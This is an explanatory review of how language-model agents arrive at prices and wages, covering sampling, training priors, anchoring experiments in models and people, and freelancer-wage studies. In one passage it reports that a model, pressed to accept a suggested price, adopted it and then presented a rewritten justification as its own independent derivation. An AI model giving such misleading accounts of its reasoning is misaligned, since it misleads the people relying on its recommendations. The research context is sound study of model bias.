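# Where language model agents' numerical choices in economic decisions come from

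## How does a language model agent arrive at a number?

A language model agent is a language model that has been given a goal, some information and often tools, and whose output a person or program carries out as a decision. Businesses have begun to let these agents make decisions about money. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. Other agents suggest wages, place bids or haggle, and most of these tasks end in a single number.

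CRA's *What happens when AI sets wages* (2025) describes an experiment in which Maxime Cohen and his co-authors gave 60,000 freelancer profiles to eight widely used models and asked each model for an hourly rate. If a model replies "$50", we can't tell from the reply alone whether the figure reflects the profile, a number mentioned in the request, or pay figures in the model's training text.

The number can also take effect before anyone reads it. In one test case from *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, set job candidates' pay by calling a software tool named set_wage. The prompt included a suggested wage of 2,180 yuan a month for the probation period. The model's call recorded 2,320 yuan, the legal minimum, and listed that minimum as the reason. In this single run, the wage clearly did not come from the suggestion.

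### How a model writes a price

A language model produces text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single digits or groups of digits. Models differ in how they split text into tokens. *Univariate to Multivariate* (2025) gives the example of 3.75, which Llama models split into four tokens (3, the point, 7 and 5), while GPT-4o-mini uses byte pair encoding, which merges frequent strings of characters into single tokens.

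The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) breaks the cycle into tokenization, autoregressive prediction (each new token depends on all the earlier ones) and sampling.

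A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score *s*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, then its probability is

exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) divided by the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*) over all tokens *j*.

Suppose that at temperature 1 the first digit of an hourly rate is a 4 with probability 20%, a 5 with 50% and a 6 with 30%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 favours the most likely digit, and the probabilities become 10.5%, 65.8% and 23.7%. Raising it to 2 brings them closer together, at 26.3%, 41.5% and 32.2%. Near zero, the program picks the 5 almost every time. Top-p limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach some share *p*, and a seed fixes the random draws so that someone can repeat a run. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, counts temperature, top-p and the seed among the choices that can change what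 an experiment finds, and wants researchers to commit to them beforehand.

When a language model writes a price digit by digit, a leading 5 could be the start of 5, 58 or 580. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) tested how much of a number the model's internal state determines before the first digit is written. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B, which uses one token per digit, series of numbers to continue, and drew 100 continuations of each. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the average of those continuations using only the model's internal activations. The probe got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. For series between −1 and 1, its mean squared error was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series. Another version of the probe recovered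 the spread of the continuations. This suggests that the model has mostly determined the number before it starts writing. Llama-2 is an old model and the task was forecasting, though there is no obvious reason why prices should work differently.

*Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) points out that the standard training objective rewards only an exact match and treats all wrong numeric tokens equally. If the training text has 60 and the tokenizer keeps two-digit numbers whole, the objective penalizes probability placed on 59 as much as probability placed on 10. The model therefore learns which numerals people tend to write in a given context, whether or not those numerals are good prices.

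A model's "price" is therefore a distribution over runs, and any one reply is a draw from it. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) measured two such distributions in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*. They asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini to act as senior pricing strategists and recommend a launch price for an organic cotton T-shirt. The product brief gave a unit cost of $12, a target margin of at least 50–60% and the price bands of competing categories. Each model answered 1,000 times with no price suggested. Claude's answers had a mean of $63.71, a standard deviation of $4.72 and a median of $65. GPT-5.4 Mini's answers had a mean of $56.97, a standard deviation of $5.35 and a median of $58.

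Suppose a manager asks GPT-5.4 Mini once and gets $55, then mentions a rival's price of $70, asks again and gets $59. The manager has learned almost nothing, because the two answers differ by less than one standard deviation. Cohen and Hage-Youssef ran 300 trials for each suggestion they tested. With 300 runs in one group, 1,000 in the other and a similar spread in both, the standard error of the difference in means is about 35 cents, so a shift of one dollar becomes detectable.

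Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. The program samples this working as well as the answer, so two runs may reach different prices because their working differed.

### Three places a rate can come from

When an agent has to propose an hourly rate for a graphic designer, one possible source of the number is the training prior, the distribution of answers the model tends to give because of its training, before the prompt supplies any relevant figure. The closest observable measure of the prior is the baseline answer, the number the model gives over many runs when the prompt suggests none. If the prompt contains facts, the baseline answer reflects them as well as the training, as with Claude's $65 for the T-shirt, which it gave after a detailed brief.

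Another source is an anchor, a number seen before a judgment that shifts the judgment towards it. For the designer, it might be a client's remark that "$60 sounds about right". Psychologists have studied this effect in people since the 1970s.

An agent can also draw on market data, such as the designer's past invoices, what comparable designers earn, or how many clients walked away at the last rate. An agent that sets prices repeatedly gets its data as a growing record. In the simulated markets of Fish and colleagues, each agent sees all the prices from every past period and the demand for its own product, but not the demand function, so it has to work out from the record how buyers respond.

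Anchors and data both reach the model as tokens in a prompt. "Comparable designers charge $60" and "the client's lucky number is 60" differ only in the words around the figure, so a good answer depends on how the model handles those words. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) makes the point more generally. A model can reach the same prediction by observing outcomes, by reading a summary of them, by being told a rate, or because a researcher has altered its internal activations, and the prediction alone does not show how much evidence supports it.

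Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle the question either. Cohen and Hage-Youssef found that when a follow-up message led Claude to replace its T-shirt price with the suggested one, it also rewrote its justification and presented the new price as if it had derived it independently. To find where a number comes from, a researcher has to change one possible source, hold the others fixed and see whether the number changes.

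### A simple weighted model

It helps to have a formula for what such an experiment measures. The simplest one treats the answer as a weighted average:

answer = *w*₁ × data + *w*₂ × anchor + *w*₃ × prior

where the weights add up to one. Give the data a weight of 0.5, the anchor 0.2 and the prior 0.3. Suppose the designer's market data point to $50 an hour and the model's training prior sits at $40. If the client mentions $60, the answer is 25 + 12 + 12 = $49. If the client mentions $30, it is 25 + 6 + 12 = $43.

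The anchoring index is the difference between the answers after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors:

anchoring index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In this example, the index is (49 − 43) / (60 − 30) = 6/30 = 0.2, which equals the anchor's weight. An index of 0 means the anchor has no influence, and an index of 1 means the model adopts the anchor outright. The data and the prior are the same in both runs, so they cancel in the subtraction and the researcher does not need to know either.

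We can find the data's weight the same way. With the anchor held at $60, raising the data from $50 to $70 raises the answer from $49 to $59, so the data's weight is 10 / 20 = 0.5. The prior's weight is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the prior is (49 − 25 − 12) / 0.3 = $40.

| Data | Anchor | Prior | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $60 | $40 | $49 |
| $50 | $30 | $40 | $43 |
| $70 | $60 | $40 | $59 |
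| $50 | none | $40 | $46.25 |

The last row, which has no anchor, assumes that the anchor's weight of 0.2 is split between the data and the prior in proportion to their own weights, which gives (25 + 12) / 0.8 = $46.25. Adding an anchor then moves the answer one fifth of the way from $46.25 towards the anchor.

Real models break these assumptions. If the relation were linear, a remark about $600 an hour would push the designer's rate to $157, but both of Cohen and Hage-Youssef's models gave a suggested price less weight the less plausible it became. Fixed weights are also doubtful. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), models predicted numbers from examples while the names of the variables hinted at a relation between them. With 20 examples in the prompt, the weight on the prior fell towards zero as more of them contradicted the hint, so *w*₃ depends on the amount of contrary data. *Evidence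 Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the simple picture, with a nearly linear relation and a prior weight between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models. But it measured log-probabilities of answers, not prices, and there too the weight changed with the channel the evidence came through.

The weights also aren't fixed for a given model. Vaccaro computed the anchoring index for 2,430 experimental set-ups, varying the model, the question, the distance of the anchor and the way the prompt delivered it, and got values from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could therefore report almost any value by choosing the set-up. The formula also has no term for words without numbers, which can have a large effect. When Fish and colleagues changed a few lines of an agent's instructions, stressing long-term profit led to consistently higher prices than mentioning that a lower price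 sells more.

A subtler problem is that the formula describes averages. Suppose the model copies the client's number in one run out of five and ignores it in the other four, answering $46.25. The mean is still $49 after an anchor of $60 and $43 after an anchor of $30, so the index is again 0.2, but no single run contains a compromise. Cohen and Hage-Youssef saw Claude's answers split into two clusters in this way after repeated requests to reconsider. It therefore helps to look at the whole distribution, as *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) does by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a range of possible numbers after a low anchor of 10 and after a high anchor of 65.

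### When moving towards a number is right

An index above zero is often reasonable. If a client who has hired ten designers this year says "$60 sounds about right", that remark is evidence, and an agent that ignored it would be discarding useful information.

Bayesian statistics, the theory of how to revise beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the right amount of movement. Suppose that the agent's own estimate is $46.25 and that its error has a standard deviation of $10. The client's figure is an independent and unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of $20. If both errors follow the normal bell curve, the best weight on the client's figure is

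10² / (10² + 20²) = 100 / 500 = 0.2

and the best answer is 46.25 + 0.2 × (60 − 46.25) = $49. This is the same $49 as before. If the number came from a roll of dice, its correct weight would be zero and the same answer would be a mistake of $2.75 an hour. An index of 0.2 can therefore be ideal or plainly wrong, depending on whether the anchor is informative (it carries evidence about the right answer, as a rival's price does) or uninformative (a random number). In practice there is a further wrinkle, because a client who wants to pay less has a reason to name a low figure, and a careful agent should correct for that before it averages anything.

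The evidence on whether models weigh figures by their reliability is mixed, and little of it concerns prices. In *Variable names provide priors*, four of the five models updated in a way consistent with Bayesian inference. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) extracted the prior that a model seemed to use on a prediction task, then compared the model's conclusions with what a Bayesian would conclude from that prior and the data. On real medical datasets the two agreed only some of the time, though the models were GPT-4-turbo and others of its era.

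Models can also follow text in the prompt when their own answer is better. *ClashEval* (2024) tested models on questions where their own answer conflicted with one in a supplied text. When only the text was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed it about 90% of the time. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o still adopted the text's wrong answer in 61% of cases and Claude Opus in 31%. Those models are long out of date, but this kind of error matters for pricing, where there is no answer key to reveal it.

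### Tests that separate the sources

The obvious first experiment is to remove the anchor. Cohen and Hage-Youssef's prompts contain one sentence of the form "An intern on the team suggested $X to be the right price", and the control version omits it but keeps the brief identical. Any reliable difference between the two distributions of answers is therefore caused by that sentence. The test can miss an influence, though, because a suggestion that matches the baseline answer won't shift the mean, however much weight it has.

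Changing the anchor avoids this problem. Cohen and Hage-Youssef used eight levels, which for Claude ranged from $10 (less than the shirt costs to make) to $1,000 and included $52, $65, $78 and $160. Two levels are enough to compute an index, but eight can also show where the anchor's effect weakens, and so whether the model checks a suggestion against the economics in the brief.

Neither experiment shows whether the pull is justified. A researcher can test this by keeping the same number but labeling it random. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, took factual questions with known numerical answers and set the anchors at 1.5 times the truth and at the truth divided by 1.5, so a true value of 60 gives anchors of 90 and 40. One version of the prompt attributes the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator, and the other to a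 reliable reference source. Jhang computes the index on logarithms, which puts questions about large and small quantities on a common scale (the designer's 0.2 becomes 0.19), and then subtracts the index for the random label from the index for the reliable one. A sensible judge who doesn't know the answer should have an index near zero with the random label and well above zero with the reliable one.

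This reasoning applies only to someone "who doesn't know the answer". A model that learned the fact in training can rightly ignore both labels. In Jhang's pilot runs, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew so many of the answers that their anchoring results could only be used descriptively. Trivia is therefore becoming a poor way to test strong models. A price has no single correct value to memorise, and the random label would work just as well in the designer's case.

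To measure how much market data influences the agent's number, researchers instead hold the anchor fixed and change the data. The designer's invoices go from $50 to $70 while the client's remark stays at $60. Cohen and Hage-Youssef did a version of this when they blurred the figures in the brief into ranges, or removed the target margin and the cost of winning a customer. Fish and colleagues note that when agents act over many periods, a researcher can reset the run to any point, change one thing and let it continue from there, which is impossible with human subjects.

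Changing only one thing in a prompt is difficult. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites evidence that varying a price in otherwise comparable prompts can also change what the model assumes about matters the prompt leaves open, such as the prices of competing products. Invoices of $70 may suggest a more senior designer, or one in a more expensive city. Part of the rise in the recommended rate would then come from the training prior for senior designers, but the experimenter would attribute all of it to the data. Stating the designer's experience and location in the prompt helps, although no prompt can state everything.

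The training prior is the hardest source to remove, because researchers can't temporarily delete what a model knows about wages. They can instead use an invented good or currency, for which no prior about the right level exists. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) does this in a pricing task. The products are synthetic, a formula that the agent never sees determines demand, and after each of 100 periods the agent learns how many units it sold and how much profit it made. One hidden parameter rescales the currency. In the single-product version, multiplying that parameter by ten makes the best price ten times as high and changes nothing else about the market. An agent should therefore end up charging ten times as much if it follows its sales data, but not if it relies on a remembered idea of what products cost.

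Even here, the prior can influence the first price, because the agent has no sales to go on yet and must draw on its training or a figure in the instructions. Running the same market from several different starting prices would show how long the first price affects later ones.

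## What does research on human anchoring show?

For about fifty years, psychologists have tested anchoring by showing one group of people a high number and another group a low one, then comparing their answers to the same question. A number people have just seen greatly shifts their estimates of facts they don't know. It is much less certain whether a random number also changes what they would pay for something. Language models learned from text that people wrote, so the human results are a natural comparison for them, although a model could show the same effect for a different reason.

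### The founding experiments

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked them to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. The wheel stopped at 10 for one group and at 65 for another. Subjects first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the first group and 45% in the second, which gives an anchoring index of (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

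People can also anchor on a number they work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards from that partial result, but by far too little.

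In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) measured how strongly anchors shift people's estimates. A calibration group first estimated a set of uncertain quantities without any anchor, much as a model does when it gives a baseline answer. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates became the low and high anchors for other people. This made the anchors about equally extreme relative to unaided guesses, so results for very different quantities could be pooled. The anchoring index, which divides the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' median estimates by the difference between the anchors, averaged about one half.

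Hardly anyone has a reason to care about these questions. Northcraft and Neale (1987) instead chose a task that people do for a living. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes how they let dozens of estate agents spend twenty minutes in a house in Tucson, Arizona, that had been officially appraised at $135,000. Each agent received ten pages of information, including recent sales nearby and the prices of other houses on the market. The packets differed only in the listing price of the house itself.

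As the listing price rose from $119,900 to $149,900 in steps of $10,000, the real estate agents' average appraisals were $114,204, $126,772, $125,041 and $128,754. Across the full range, the index is 14,550 / 30,000 = 0.49. But the first $10,000 increase in the listing price added $12,568 to the average appraisal, and the remaining $20,000 added less than $2,000. The agents may have stopped believing the higher prices, or the groups may have been too small to give a smooth curve. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations, so people's explanations of where a number came from seem to be about as unreliable as a model's.

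Northcraft and Neale gave business students the same house-valuation exercise as real estate agents. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman gave the anchoring index as 0.48 for the students and 0.41 for the agents. Some of the movement toward the listing price may be justified, because a listing price carries information about a house's value.

### Can a random number change what people would pay?

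A social security number contains no information about the value of a keyboard. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 MBA students six products with an average retail price of about $70. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. A random price determined whether a student actually bought a product and for how much, so students did best by stating their true maximum.

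Students with high digits bid much more than students with low digits. The table compares the fifth of the class with the lowest digits to the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Average bid, lowest digits | Average bid, highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
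| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

If the digits were spread evenly, the two groups' anchors were about $80 apart on average, and the index ranges from roughly 0.14 for the chocolates to 0.49 for the keyboard. Each fifth of the class had only about eleven people, though. The correlations between digits and bids ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, so the digits account for about 10% to 27% of the variation in bids.

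More than 95% of the students still valued the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and his colleagues concluded that people know how products compare but not what any of them is worth in dollars, so they base their first valuation on the first price they consider and keep later valuations consistent with it. The researchers call this coherent arbitrariness. If they are right, an orderly demand curve does not show that buyers had stable values beforehand.

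A follow-up experiment used a product that has no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched noise played through headphones. After hearing a 30-second sample, some of the 132 participants were asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others were asked the same about 50 cents, and the rest got no such question. They all then stated the lowest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. The averages were 39.8 cents after the low anchor, 59.6 cents after the high one and 43.9 cents with no anchor. The index is again 0.49, and the high anchor accounted for about four fifths of the difference between the two anchored groups.

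Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller difference between the groups, which was not statistically significant. They also argued that readers should be cautious about any surprising result that rests on one study. Suppose that one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and that an experiment detects an effect 80% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. Out of 1,000 such experiments, 80 will detect a real effect and 45 will report a false one, so only 64% of the significant results (80 / 125) will be right. Independent replications can raise that figure.

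Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the findings on how anchors affect valuations as inconsistent, unlike those from the classic estimation tasks. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled the experiments on willingness to pay and on willingness to accept (the lowest payment a person would take) and found a moderate effect on average. So random anchors probably affect valuations somewhat, but the threefold differences in the table above are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

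### How well do the factual results hold up?

Anchoring effects on factual estimates have replicated far better. The Many Labs project (2014) ran the same set of well-known psychology experiments on 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all. Four of the questions came from Jacowitz and Kahneman, and anchoring appeared clearly on all four.

*Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines a question on which the difference between groups was smaller in a replication than in the original study, but the published effect size was larger. The question asked for the distance from San Francisco to New York, with anchors of 1,500 and 6,000 miles. The two groups answered about 2,600 and 4,000 miles in the original study, and about 2,850 and 3,990 in the replication. The anchoring index, which is the difference between the groups' answers divided by the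 difference between the anchors, fell from 0.31 to 0.25. The effect size may have risen partly because the two studies computed it differently. An effect size is also divided by the spread of the answers, so it can rise while the difference between the groups shrinks, if the spread shrinks proportionally more.

This matters for comparing people with models because a model's answers to one prompt often vary less than a crowd's, so an effect that is large in standard deviations can be commercially trivial. Claude's 1,000 baseline prices for the T-shirt had a standard deviation of only $4.72, so a shift of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists call large, would be less than $4. The index for that shift would be about 0.15 if the anchors were $52 and $78, and about 0.004 if they were $10 and $1,000.

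Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, is the most complete summary of the human evidence. They found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means about 80% of people who see a high anchor answer above the average of those who see a low one.

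That average covers very different experiments. About 94% of the variation between the results reflects real differences in the effect rather than sampling error. Schley and Weingarten find weaker effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number, when it measures something else (such as a length shown before people estimate a price), or when people see it without comparing it to anything. Part of ordinary anchoring may therefore be people treating the number as a hint, which is reasonable unless they know it is random.

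A meta-analysis can't establish on its own that making an anchor less informative reduces its effect, since studies with random anchors may differ from the others in many ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that varied features such as how informative the anchor was. Less informative anchors again had smaller effects. This supports Jhang's use of random and reliable labels with models.

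### Property professionals with an asking price

The closest human comparison to an agent that recommends prices is a professional who receives a proposed price along with a description. *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions* (Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues, 2026) tested 170 Polish valuers, brokers, property managers and academics. Five specialists first valued a flat from a short description, and their valuations averaged 217,000 zloty, with a standard deviation of about 13,000. The researchers set anchors six standard deviations below and above that average, at 139,000 and 295,000 zloty, and added a sentence to the description giving one of them as the proposed price.

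The professionals who saw the low price valued the flat at 195,882 zloty on average, and those who saw the high one valued it at 267,508. The index is 71,626 / 156,000 = 0.46. A few very high answers, including one of 550,000 zloty, inflate it slightly, and using medians gives 0.40. Both figures are close to what Northcraft and Neale found in Tucson four decades earlier. In Brazil, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an index of 0.67 for estate agents and a higher one for students.

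Kazak and colleagues' test can't really show their conclusion that experience offers no protection against anchoring. They correlated years of experience with the valuation error, counting overvaluations as positive and undervaluations as negative. Suppose veterans move half as far towards an anchor as beginners do. Veterans who saw the high price would then have lower errors than beginners who saw it, and veterans who saw the low price would have higher errors than beginners who saw that one. These differences would roughly cancel out across the whole sample, leaving a correlation near zero even though experience had halved the effect.

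Other evidence suggests that experience reduces anchoring somewhat. *It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2017) asked people what wage they would require for a work task, and those with less education and less time in the labour market followed the anchor more closely. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* reports that the usual tests don't reliably measure how prone an individual is to anchoring. This makes such comparisons difficult, even when the average effect is solid.

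Węgrzyn and Kuta (2024), in *The Effect of Anchoring Bias on the Estimation of Asking and Transaction Prices*, tested whether a number unrelated to a flat affects estimates of its price. They gave 107 students in Krakow details of three similar flats and asked them to estimate the price of a fourth. About two thirds of the students first wrote down the last three digits of their phone number, but were not asked to treat them as a price. The regression suggests that these digits could shift estimates by up to 10.5% of the developer's asking price. However, this is one small classroom experiment, and it used the type of anchor for which Schley and Weingarten find the weakest effects.

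### Why do people move towards the number?

Psychologists still disagree about how to explain anchoring. The disagreement is useful here because the rival explanations lead to different predictions. Each can be applied to the graphic designer from the previous section.

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, keeps adjusting until they reach the first value that seems acceptable. Suppose that any rate from $40 to $60 an hour seems plausible for the designer. Someone who starts at $90 stops at $60, and someone who starts at $20 stops at $40. The index is 20 / 70 = 0.29, even though both people rejected their anchors as implausible.

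Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, expressed this as a formula in which the total adjustment is the number of jumps times the size of each jump, with a fixed pause before each. If the person who starts at $90 moves $5 every two seconds, they need twelve seconds to reach $60. If someone interrupts them after six seconds, they answer $75. Röseler and colleagues cite some direct evidence for such steps from an experiment by Frech and others (2020), in which people in a price negotiation recorded every adjustment they made. They moved in one direction, by smaller and smaller amounts.

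Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective retrieval in 1997, calling it selective accessibility. On this account, asking whether the designer is worth more or less than $90 makes people consider whether $90 could be right. They think of facts that would fit, such as an impressive portfolio or an expensive city. Those facts are still on their minds when they name a rate, so they name a high one. They base the rate on those facts instead of adjusting down from $90.

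Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory holds that an anchor changes how people use numbers, not their opinion of what they are judging. A person may have a steady impression that the designer's work is "moderately well paid". Once they hear about someone who charges $500 an hour, $60 sounds low to them, so they express the same impression as $80. The effect should therefore disappear if they answer on another scale, for example by choosing which of several other workers' pay the designer's should match.

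Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) argue that anchoring can be a rational use of limited effort. In their model, a person starts at the anchor, considers random changes and tends to keep those that make the estimate more plausible. On average, each step removes a roughly constant share of the remaining error. If that share is a fifth, and the person would reach $50 given unlimited time, then starting from $90 they reach about $63 after five steps and $54 after ten. The sixth step brings the estimate $2.60 closer to $50, and the eleventh less than a dollar. Eventually another step isn't worth the effort, so it is sensible to stop even though the estimate is still too high. It makes sense to take more steps when the stakes are higher and fewer when time is more valuable.

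To test these ideas on a model, researchers need equivalents of the conditions in the human studies. Expertise corresponds to how accurately the model can recall the quantity, and longer thought corresponds to how much reasoning it writes before answering. Incentives have no close equivalent, because a promised reward is only more text in the prompt.

| Explanation | Implausible anchors | Expertise | Incentives | Longer thought |
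|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | The effect levels off once the anchor is outside the plausible range | Smaller effect, because the plausible range is narrower | Smaller effect, if people know which way to move | Smaller effect |
| Selective retrieval | No more effect than the nearest plausible anchor | Unclear, because experts can recall more facts on either side | Little change | Little change, unless people look for contrary facts |
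| Scale distortion | Strong effect, because extreme figures make ordinary ones sound small | Smaller effect for people who use the unit daily | Little change | Little change |
| Rational use of limited effort | The effect grows with the distance of the anchor | Smaller effect, because each step is better informed | Smaller effect | Smaller effect |

### What the tests of these explanations found

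Even absurd anchors shift people's estimates. In an experiment that Plous describes, Quattrone and colleagues (1984) asked whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and whether an average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53. These anchors moved estimates as much as plausible ones did. Quattrone's team concluded that the effect grows as anchors become more extreme, then levels off. The metastudy also found larger effects with more extreme anchors.

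If the effect of anchors levels off in dollars, the index falls as the anchors move further apart. Suppose the designer's rate differs by at most $10 between two anchors, however far apart they are. The index is then at most 0.2 when the anchors are $50 apart and at most 0.02 when they are $500 apart. A model that gives an implausible price less weight, as both of Cohen and Hage-Youssef's models did, may therefore be behaving much as people do. Checking this requires the answers in dollars as well as the index.

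Studies conflict on whether incentives reduce anchoring. Payments had no effect on it in Tversky and Kahneman's work, Schley and Weingarten found weaker anchoring in experiments that offered rewards, and the metastudy, which manipulated incentives directly, found little or no effect. I would give the metastudy the most weight because of the differences between studies discussed above. Its result counts somewhat against the idea that people stop adjusting early because accuracy isn't worth the effort.

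In the metastudy, higher self-rated knowledge was associated with smaller anchoring effects. This result is consistent with most of the explanations in the table, so it does little to distinguish between them.

Varying people's time and attention separates these explanations better. The metastudy found stronger anchoring when people had to keep something else in mind while they answered, as both adjustment and limited effort predict. Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time pressure in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint of either twice or half the true figure. High hints produced estimates about 1,570 kilometres longer than low ones. The gap was about 1,630 kilometres for people with a two-minute limit and 1,510 for the rest, a difference well within chance. However, people with the limit didn't report feeling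 more hurried than the others, so the pressure may have been too mild.

Röseler and colleagues regard selective retrieval as falsified after attempts to repeat its key experiments failed, and it also fits the metastudy's results less well than adjustment does. Another account that fits those results well attributes anchoring to noise, meaning that an anchor has more influence when a person's own estimates are less certain. This is close to the Bayesian rule from the previous section.

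In support of the limited-effort account, Lieder and colleagues found that people relied more on an anchor when taking longer was penalized more heavily. Röseler and colleagues object that the task differed so much from a standard anchoring experiment that it is hard to tell whether the effect was anchoring.

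## What price or wage does a model give when the prompt suggests none?

When the prompt suggests no figure, language models often recommend high wages. In the largest test, eight models set freelancers' rates 30% to 94% above what the freelancers were asking. Models come much closer to official wages for skilled American jobs, so the error seems to depend on how closely the market resembles the one described in their training text.

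### Freelancers' hourly rates

In *When AI Sets Wages*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai took the first 10,000 profiles that a large freelance platform listed in each of six categories, including bookkeeping, web development and graphic design. They told the model that it was an expert in setting "the right hourly rate" for contractors, then gave it the freelancer's services, description and location. They left out the rate the freelancer had posted. They collected one answer from each of eight models for each of the 60,000 profiles.

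The rates freelancers posted averaged $23.60 an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recommendations averaged $30.72, the lowest of the eight models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged $45.77, the highest. The recommendations were higher than the posted rates in all six categories, for both new and experienced workers. McGill University's *When AI is used to set wages, it sets them higher* (2025) describes the $23.60 as a wage that humans recommended, but it is the average of what freelancers asked for their own work.

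The rates also differed between models, with Gemini's average 49% above Claude's on identical profiles. A freelancer's rate would therefore have depended heavily on which model the platform used. All eight models have since been superseded, so their dollar figures are out of date, but newer models differ too, as the two baseline T-shirt prices of about $57 and $64 showed.

To find out which details affected the rate, Cohen and colleagues copied profiles and changed one detail at a time. They report these tests for GPT-4o and say that the other models behaved similarly. The table shows the results of changing only the country.

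| Original listings | Freelancers' own average | GPT-4o, location given as Philippines | GPT-4o, location given as US |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (4,876) | $58.76 | $32.81 | $71.12 |
| Philippines (10,694) | $12.41 | $19.07 | $39.40 |

Changing the country roughly doubled or halved the rate in both rows. The rest of the profile also mattered. When both sets of listings showed the same country, GPT-4o set rates 1.7 to 1.8 times as high for the American ones as for the Philippine ones. Together, these effects make its average rate for real American listings 3.7 times its average for real Philippine ones. The freelancers' own averages differ by a factor of 4.7. GPT-4o's ratio is smaller because it overshot the Philippine rates by 54% and the American rates by only 21%.

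For a photo editor with more than 500 completed jobs, GPT-4o suggested $35 when the location was American and $25 when it was Philippine, both round numbers. It justified the $25 partly by the need to "build initial momentum" on a new platform, which is an odd reason given the editor's experience.

Cohen and colleagues call the location gap a bias, but location is useful evidence for a freelancer who wants to know what clients will pay, and a tool that ignored it could suggest rates too high for Filipino freelancers to find work. A platform that wants equal pay for equal work would want the model to ignore location, and prompting can partly achieve this. For the Philippine listings, one sentence telling GPT-4o not to use the location cut the gap from 106.6% to 54.1%, and a longer instruction headed "IMPORTANT" cut it to 24.7%.

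After the one-sentence instruction, GPT-4o's rate with a Philippine location rose from $19.07 to $24.70, while its rate with an American location fell only slightly, from $39.40 to $38.12. The rise in the Philippine rate accounted for about four fifths of the narrowing between the two. When GPT-4o put less weight on the country, its default was evidently closer to American pay than to Philippine pay.

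The results for age were different. The researchers had ChatGPT remove every sign of age and experience from the profiles, then added a sentence such as "Hi! I am 22 years old." GPT-4o's average was $25.21 at age 22, $34.07 at 37 and $36.80 at 60, a 46% premium for the oldest over the youngest. (The paper prints slightly different averages in one place, but only these match the premium it reports.) When the prompt told the model to ignore age, the premium was 47%, and with the forceful version of that instruction it was 43%.

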